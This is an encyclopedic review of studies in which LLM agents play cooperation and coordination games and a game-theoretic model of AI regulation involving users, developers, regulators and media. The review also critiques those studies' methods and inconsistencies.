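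With messages, Llama cooperated more in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less in Vietnamese. GPT-4o cooperated slightly less in all three languages. The group concludes that communication fosters cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its results support this for only one of the two models, and in only two of the three languages.

In the Battle of the Sexes, messages mostly made coordination worse, which is surprising because they should help players agree on an option. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate agreement over ten rounds, but with them it improved only a little. These results are unstable, partly because the group ran only a third as many games as for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers measured message length and counted frequent words but did not examine whether the agents kept their promises, so it is unknown why messages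 made coordination worse.

### Public goods and inferred strategies

A workshop at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology led to a larger extension of FAIRGAME. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) added a three-player game and a way to infer an agent's strategy from its moves. Only two of its 16 co-authors, Buscemi and Han, had also co-written FAIRGAME.

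In the new game, a public goods game, each of three agents can pay 10 into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they paid. If *k* agents contribute, a contributor's payoff is 10*rk*/3 − 10, and an agent that keeps its money gets 10*rk*/3. With *r* = 2, a contribution of 10 returns only 6.67 to the agent that made it, so each agent always does better by keeping its money. But if all three contribute, each makes a profit of 10.

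GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten rounds each in English and Vietnamese, with *r* at 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Contributions rose with *r* and fell as the game went on, often sooner in Vietnamese. Agents with a selfish personality contributed almost nothing. With a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, whereas Mistral behaved almost identically in both. The average curves come from only six to ten runs per model, so small differences between models mean little. For example, the group attributes a "prosocial bias" to Claude because it contributed about 2% of the time under selfish instructions, when the others were at or near zero.

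The classifiers answer a different question. Two agents that both cooperate half the time may be following quite different rules, and an average hides this. Huynh and colleagues used a method that Di Stefano, Han and two co-authors had published in 2023, which is the one clearly documented contribution of Di Stefano to this line of work. They generated artificial games by players with four known strategies:

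- Always Cooperate
- Always Defect
- Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move
- Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which keeps its choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one

In some of these games, players made the wrong move 5% of the time, to imitate the randomness of LLMs. The researchers encoded each round as the previous outcome plus the current move, and trained several kinds of program to identify the strategy. The best, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), was about 94% accurate on the games with errors. They then applied the LSTM to games played by LLMs and kept only the cases where its confidence was more than 90%.

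By this measure, Llama 3.1 most often resembled Win-Stay-Lose-Shift (46.5%), and GPT-4o had the lowest share of Always Defect (10.2%). These labels deserve little trust because the paper is inconsistent about them. According to its conclusion, Llama frequently plays Always Defect, which contradicts the 46.5%. The main results show the most defection in Arabic and Vietnamese, but the appendix shows the most defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese.

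Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift equally well, so no classifier can tell which strategy produced them. Han and colleagues therefore first checked which of the four rules fitted a game exactly and used an LSTM only for the rest. About 95% of the games labelled Tit-for-Tat and 97% of those labelled Win-Stay-Lose-Shift fitted none of the four rules exactly, so these labels show only which textbook strategy the moves resemble most.

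### Newer models

In the same 2026 study, the researchers repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with five newer models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Buscemi contributed to the method and resources and helped revise the text. The researchers multiplied all penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 across tests, as if switching from euros to cents. In theory this should not affect the models' choices, because each option remains as good or bad relative to the others. An earlier test by Huynh and colleagues, with three multipliers, had suggested that LLMs do react to such scaling.

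All five models reacted to the size of the penalties, but in different ways. Over 200,000 decisions, Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% at the smallest penalties to 91% when they were twice the original. Claude's stayed between 37% and 45%, and Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. These results also address the objection from prior knowledge. A model that recognised the game and simply applied the textbook would behave the same at every scale, so knowledge of the theory cannot fully explain the results.

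Later results confirmed the influence of language but not the advantage of English. At the original penalties, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated most in English (86%), Claude Haiku 4.5 in Chinese (69%) and Grok in Vietnamese (99%). Language alone explained 1.5% of the variation between conditions, and the combination of model and language explained 17%. The tests still used the faulty Arabic and Chinese templates, so these figures reflect the particular prompts more than the languages.

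Assigned personalities had much less reliable effects than in 2025. Qwen cooperated in 80% of its decisions when the prompt called it selfish and in only 7% when it called it cooperative. Grok was also more cooperative as a "selfish" agent with every set of penalties, and all five models were more cooperative as "selfish" agents with the two smallest sets. Han and colleagues think the interrogation story may explain the results for Qwen and Grok, since a "cooperative" suspect might cooperate with the police.

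Independent work confirms that models differ greatly, but also shows that rankings quickly go out of date. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, using random letters as option names to rule out a preference for the first option. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to the 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Coordination was fairly similar across the 25 models, although it had differed greatly among the four models of 2025.

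Affonso's results on the last round are clearer. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, when backward induction predicts no cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time until round nine and then always defected. The strongest models played each condition only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the two models is too large to be an accident.

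The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that Gemini agents competed when told to maximise their profit in the current round, and cooperated when the prompt mentioned several rounds and explained the benefits of mutual restraint. The second prompt practically spelled out the cooperative strategy, so the result is weak evidence that the agents are disposed to cooperate.

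The 2025 finding that LLMs adapt sensibly to incentives looks the most doubtful. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026), a study by Han and several of the Vietnamese researchers without Buscemi, gave six agents 40 units each and asked them to collect 120 for a common pool. If they fell short, they risked losing the units they had kept. At a risk of 10%, an agent expects to keep 36 units if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone contributes an equal share, so contributing makes no sense.

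Four of the five models nevertheless paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. Several could tell which choice was worth more at a given risk, but their payments hardly changed. These models can apparently know the right answer without acting on it, which weakens the objection from prior knowledge but makes their cooperation harder to interpret.

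Huynh and colleagues also placed models one at a time among five scripted players who never contributed, so the group could not reach its target. Every model still contributed something. When a model plays only against copies of itself, as in all the FAIRGAME experiments described here, a fixed habit of sharing looks the same as a considered decision to cooperate.

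## Game models of AI regulation

The first games in FAIRGAME came from textbooks. In March 2025, Buscemi also began to work on a game about AI regulation, in which LLM agents play users, AI developers and regulators.

### The Anh Han and the Teesside workshops

The game comes from a group around The Anh Han, a co-author of FAIRGAME who has been a professor of computer science at Teesside University in north-east England since May 2021. Much of Han's work is about races to build powerful AI, in which competitors may neglect safety to get ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, has supported this research. Its *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* lists one grant of $224,747.

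The institute also funds a series of workshops at Teesside called "AI Governance Modelling". The regulation game came out of the March 2024 workshop, in which Buscemi did not take part. He and Proverbio joined the next one, from 10 to 12 March 2025, when the programme also included simulations with LLMs. Teesside University lists three papers as results of the 2025 workshop, each co-authored by all 18 participants. Buscemi is joint first author of one, with Proverbio and Paolo Bova of Teesside. He and Proverbio took part again in March 2026.

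### Evolutionary game theory

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread in a population when the more successful ones are copied, without assuming that players are rational. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain animal behaviour. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes how it can also be used to study safety in AI races. It suits the study of regulation because companies and officials rarely have complete information but can see who is doing well.

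Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, the paper that introduced the regulation game, used three populations of 100 players each: users, developers and regulators. Every game involves one player from each population. From time to time, a player A compares its average payoff *f*<sub>A</sub> with the payoff *f*<sub>B</sub> of a random player B from the same population, and copies B's strategy with probability

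*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

β determines how much payoffs affect copying. If it is zero, a player copies half the time, whatever the payoffs. The researchers set it to 0.1, so a player who could gain 4 by copying does so only about 60% of the time. Very rarely, a player tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculated the share of time the populations spend in each combination of strategies in the long run.

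### Users, developers and regulators

Each player has two options. A user either trusts and adopts an AI system or rejects it. A developer either complies with the safety rules or cuts corners. A regulator either enforces the rules or is lenient.

A user gains 4 from a safe system and nothing from rejecting one. Developers and regulators also get 4 each when a user adopts the system, the developers from sales and the regulators from funding that grows with the use of AI. Compliance costs the developer 0.5, and a developer caught cutting corners loses 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 in one version and 5 in another, plus 0.5 for punishing an offender. In return, the government may pay the regulator a reward, *R*, for each offender it catches. If the user adopts the system, the payoffs are:

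| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff, low cost | Regulator's payoff, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Complies | Is lenient | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cuts corners | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 + *R* | −1.5 + *R* |
| Cuts corners | Is lenient | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under a lenient regulator, a developer gains 4 by cutting corners and 3.5 by complying. Enforcement lowers the gain from cutting corners to 2.5, so complying becomes the better choice. In a mixed population, complying is better if the share of trusting users multiplied by the share of enforcing regulators is more than a third (the 0.5 a developer loses by complying, divided by the 1.5 penalty).

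The difficulty is getting regulators to enforce the rules. When the developer cuts corners, a regulator gains from enforcing only if 3 + *R* is more than 4, so the reward *R* must exceed 1. At the high cost, it must exceed 5.5. When the developer complies, the regulator loses by enforcing, however large the reward. A reward can therefore set off a cycle in which regulators enforce to collect it and developers begin to comply. Regulators then stop enforcing because there is nobody left to catch, and developers cut corners again.

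The outcome also depends on what an unsafe system is worth to its user. If it still has some value, users adopt it anyway. If it does harm, Alalawi and colleagues found that rewards alone never led to lasting trust. In the later experiments with LLMs, an unsafe system was worth either 0.8 or −0.4 to the user. The researchers called the second case highly detrimental, but the loss is only a tenth of the gain from a safe system. Users would gain on average from trusting as soon as one developer in eleven complied. The game is therefore a better model of products that disappoint or do minor harm than of disasters.

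### Conditional trust

With conditional trust, users can see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is known to enforce the rules. This changes the payoffs in the two rows of the table where the regulator is lenient. Users don't adopt the AI in those cases, so the regulator gets nothing, and the developer gets 0 for cutting corners or −0.5 for complying.

At the low cost, a regulator facing a compliant developer now gets 3.5 for enforcing and 0 for leniency, whereas leniency used to be the better choice. The developer complies because it gets 3.5 for complying and 2.5 for not complying, and the user gains 4. Nobody has a reason to change strategy, even if the government pays no reward. Alalawi and colleagues found that in this version the populations mostly ended up with trust, compliance and enforcement, whether or not unsafe AI did harm.

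At the high enforcement cost of 5, enforcing the rules against a compliant developer gives the regulator −1, which is worse than the 0 for leniency. Conditional trust can sustain enforcement only if enforcement costs less than the 4 the regulator gains from adoption. At a cost of 5, the best result was another cycle, and only with a sufficiently high reward. When unsafe AI still had some value, conditional trust reduced adoption because users rejected products they would otherwise have used with a small benefit.

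### How GPT-4o and Mistral Large played

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues used FAIRGAME to run the same game with LLM agents. GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three parts, and the agents could not exchange messages. The group tested single-round and ten-round games, with and without conditional trust, at both costs and with various rewards.

In single rounds, conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. Without it, GPT-4o's user agents mostly rejected AI, its developers sometimes complied, and its regulators enforced more often when the reward was higher. Conditional trust made GPT-4o's agents more trusting and compliant. Mistral's agents mostly chose trust, compliance and enforcement without conditional trust, but when it was added, the users rejected AI, the developers cut corners and the regulators were lenient.

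In theory, conditional trust should work at the low enforcement cost and fail at the high one. GPT-4o matched the theory at the low cost and Mistral at the high cost, but each model behaved much the same at both, so the cost apparently had little effect on them. Even a perfect match would have been weak support for the theory, because the LLM agents chose individually and there was no population in which successful strategies could spread.

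The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes in general terms that conditional trust "may deteriorate the 'social pact'". In single rounds, this is true of Mistral but not of GPT-4o. The abstract also states that rewards are effective "in case of full trust by users", which seems to mean the version without conditional trust. In that version, GPT-4o's users mostly did not trust at all.

Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while those playing users showed little trust throughout. Higher rewards made distrust more likely. Mistral's agents cooperated less at first but recovered after a few rounds, and mostly ended up with trust and compliance. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of conditional trust in the longer games. According to the results section, Mistral's agents usually trusted and complied even with conditional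 trust, but according to the discussion, the user agents of both models would not trust in this case.

The group also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user, an aggressive developer or a strict regulator. These games were single rounds with conditional trust, the low cost and harmful unsafe AI, for which the theory predicts full cooperation. With both models, users now mostly rejected the AI, developers cut corners and regulators were lenient, although GPT-4o's users trusted somewhat more when the regulator had a personality. A sentence about one of the three agents was apparently enough to overturn GPT-4o's earlier cooperative result. Buscemi and his co-authors see specifying a personality as an advantage because it made the two models agree more closely. The change could equally mean that GPT-4o's earlier cooperation was fragile.

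### Was the game new to the models?

LLMs may just repeat what they have read about a game, as with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Buscemi and colleagues argue that this cannot have happened here, because the game "is not standard in the literature" and so was absent from the training data.

The claim is too strong. Alalawi and colleagues published the same payoff tables and an analysis of which strategies succeed in March 2024, about a year before the experiments. The argument therefore holds only for language models whose training data ended before then, and the 2025 paper doesn't give those dates. Alalawi's group also cites earlier games with three populations, including a 2016 model of the state, business and civil society and a 2019 model of health care. Still, the regulation game is much less familiar than the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the language models often departed from the theory, which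 suggests that they were not reproducing a known solution.

Training data could also have made GPT-4o's users distrustful. The group suggests that their distrust reflects real public opinion, since surveys find that people trust AI only partly. But Mistral Large presumably learned from much of the same public text, and its users were trusting in the same game. The group describes its explanations as hypotheses that still need testing.

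### The media as a soft regulator

Conditional trust requires users to have free information about which regulators do their job. The other two papers from the 2025 workshop are about journalists and other commentators who might supply it. Public criticism can also change products without a regulator's involvement. In 2024, for example, Google adjusted its AI search answers after the press reported that they had recommended adding glue to pizza.

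Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added commentators to the game as a fourth population with interests of their own. A commentator can pay for an investigation, which always gives the right answer, or save the money and guess. Users either follow the recommendation or never adopt AI. Investigating pays if

*y* · *p* · (*b* + *w*) > *c*

where *y* is the share of users who follow recommendations, *p* the probability that a guess is wrong, *b* the gain in reputation from a correct recommendation, *w* the damage from a wrong one, and *c* the cost of the investigation. Suppose that all users follow recommendations, half of all guesses are wrong and the damage is 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 then pays if there is any gain in reputation at all, but one that costs 5 pays only if the gain is greater than 9.

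If commentators reliably investigate developers, nobody buys unsafe products, so a developer gets a payoff of 3.5 for a safe product and 0 for an unsafe one. Enforcement by a regulator changes the payoff by only 1, so in this game losing customers deters developers more than a fine does. Developers comply, and regulators avoid the expense of enforcement. If commentators investigate the regulators instead, the result is the game with conditional trust, which also fails when enforcement is too expensive and unsafe AI still has some value.

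GPT-4o and Mistral Large played this game too, in single rounds. Commentators investigated when the gain in reputation was high enough. Users adopted AI, and developers mostly complied if the commentators investigated them. Regulators were mostly lenient even when investigated, which contradicts the theory.

The prompt makes these results harder to interpret. It describes each role's choices in words, then lists the payoffs for "Option A" and "Option B" without explaining which option corresponds to which choice. For users, developers and regulators, the description begins with the uncooperative choice, but Option A in the payoffs is the cooperative one. An LLM that took Option A to be the first choice described would have been recorded as choosing the opposite of what it intended. The order would not affect an LLM that looked only at the payoffs, but its choices would then reveal little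 about its attitude to regulation.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the regulator and uses no LLMs. Users can adopt every product, reject every product, or follow one of two media outlets. The good outlet charges a fee and judges developers correctly with probability *q*, while the bad one is free and guesses.

In one example from the paper, *q* is 0.9, a developer earns 0.4 from each adoption, and safety costs 0.1. If all users follow the good outlet, a safe developer makes 0.26 on average and an unsafe one 0.04. If all users adopt blindly, the safe developer makes 0.3 and the unsafe one 0.4. These payoffs imply that a safe developer makes more than an unsafe one when more than about 31% of users follow the good outlet.

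The system therefore doesn't settle. When most products are safe, users can save the fee by adopting blindly. Unsafe developers then exploit them until the good outlet is worth the fee again. In the group's calculations, cooperation collapsed if the fee rose above about 0.35 or the cost of safety above about 0.25, and less accurate reporting lowered these limits.

Even with favourable settings, 38.6% of 1,172,286 starting points led to a state in which all products were unsafe and nobody adopted any. The populations could escape this state in simulations where 50 developers and 100 users occasionally tried something new. The paper's abstract calls the media "a powerful soft regulator", which seems generous given how many starting points led to unsafe products. The group adds that government enforcement is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances. The game counts only harm to the person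 who uses the product, and its media outlets make random errors but have no political or commercial bias.

Users can also check AI products themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Han's group that Buscemi did not co-write, criticises the earlier models for equating trust with adoption. It defines trust as checking less often. A user might check a product three times, find it safe, and then check only one time in ten. Over ten rounds, this costs 37% as much as constant checking. In this model, safe AI becomes widespread if the penalty for unsafe AI is greater than the cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. If users trust completely, developers can shift more and more risk onto them.

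### Policy views

The papers Buscemi co-authored give fairly cautious policy advice. Buscemi and colleagues recommend that regulators keep enforcement costs manageable, be good at identifying offenders, and have a reputation that users can see and rely on. Balabanova and colleagues call for more openness about AI systems and from developers and regulators as institutions, because this would make investigations cheaper.

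Most of this advice follows from the payoffs and was already in the 2024 paper by Alalawi and colleagues, who suggested, for example, that governments build up their own capacity to assess large AI systems. The LLM experiments add little support for the advice, since conditional trust had opposite effects in the two models. They better support the group's warning against automating governance, "especially for AI development and regulation". An authority that asked LLMs for advice on a rule might get different answers from different companies' models.

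The group acknowledges that its game is very simple. Each agent stands for the average user, developer or regulator, so users cannot choose between products and companies cannot move to a country with weaker rules. Developers do not compete with one another either, although Han's earlier work is about such races. The numbers in the payoff table are illustrative, so a threshold such as a reward of 5.5 has no direct equivalent in euros.

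These are the joint opinions of 18 people. Buscemi does not seem to have given his own views on AI regulation in any published interview or talk.
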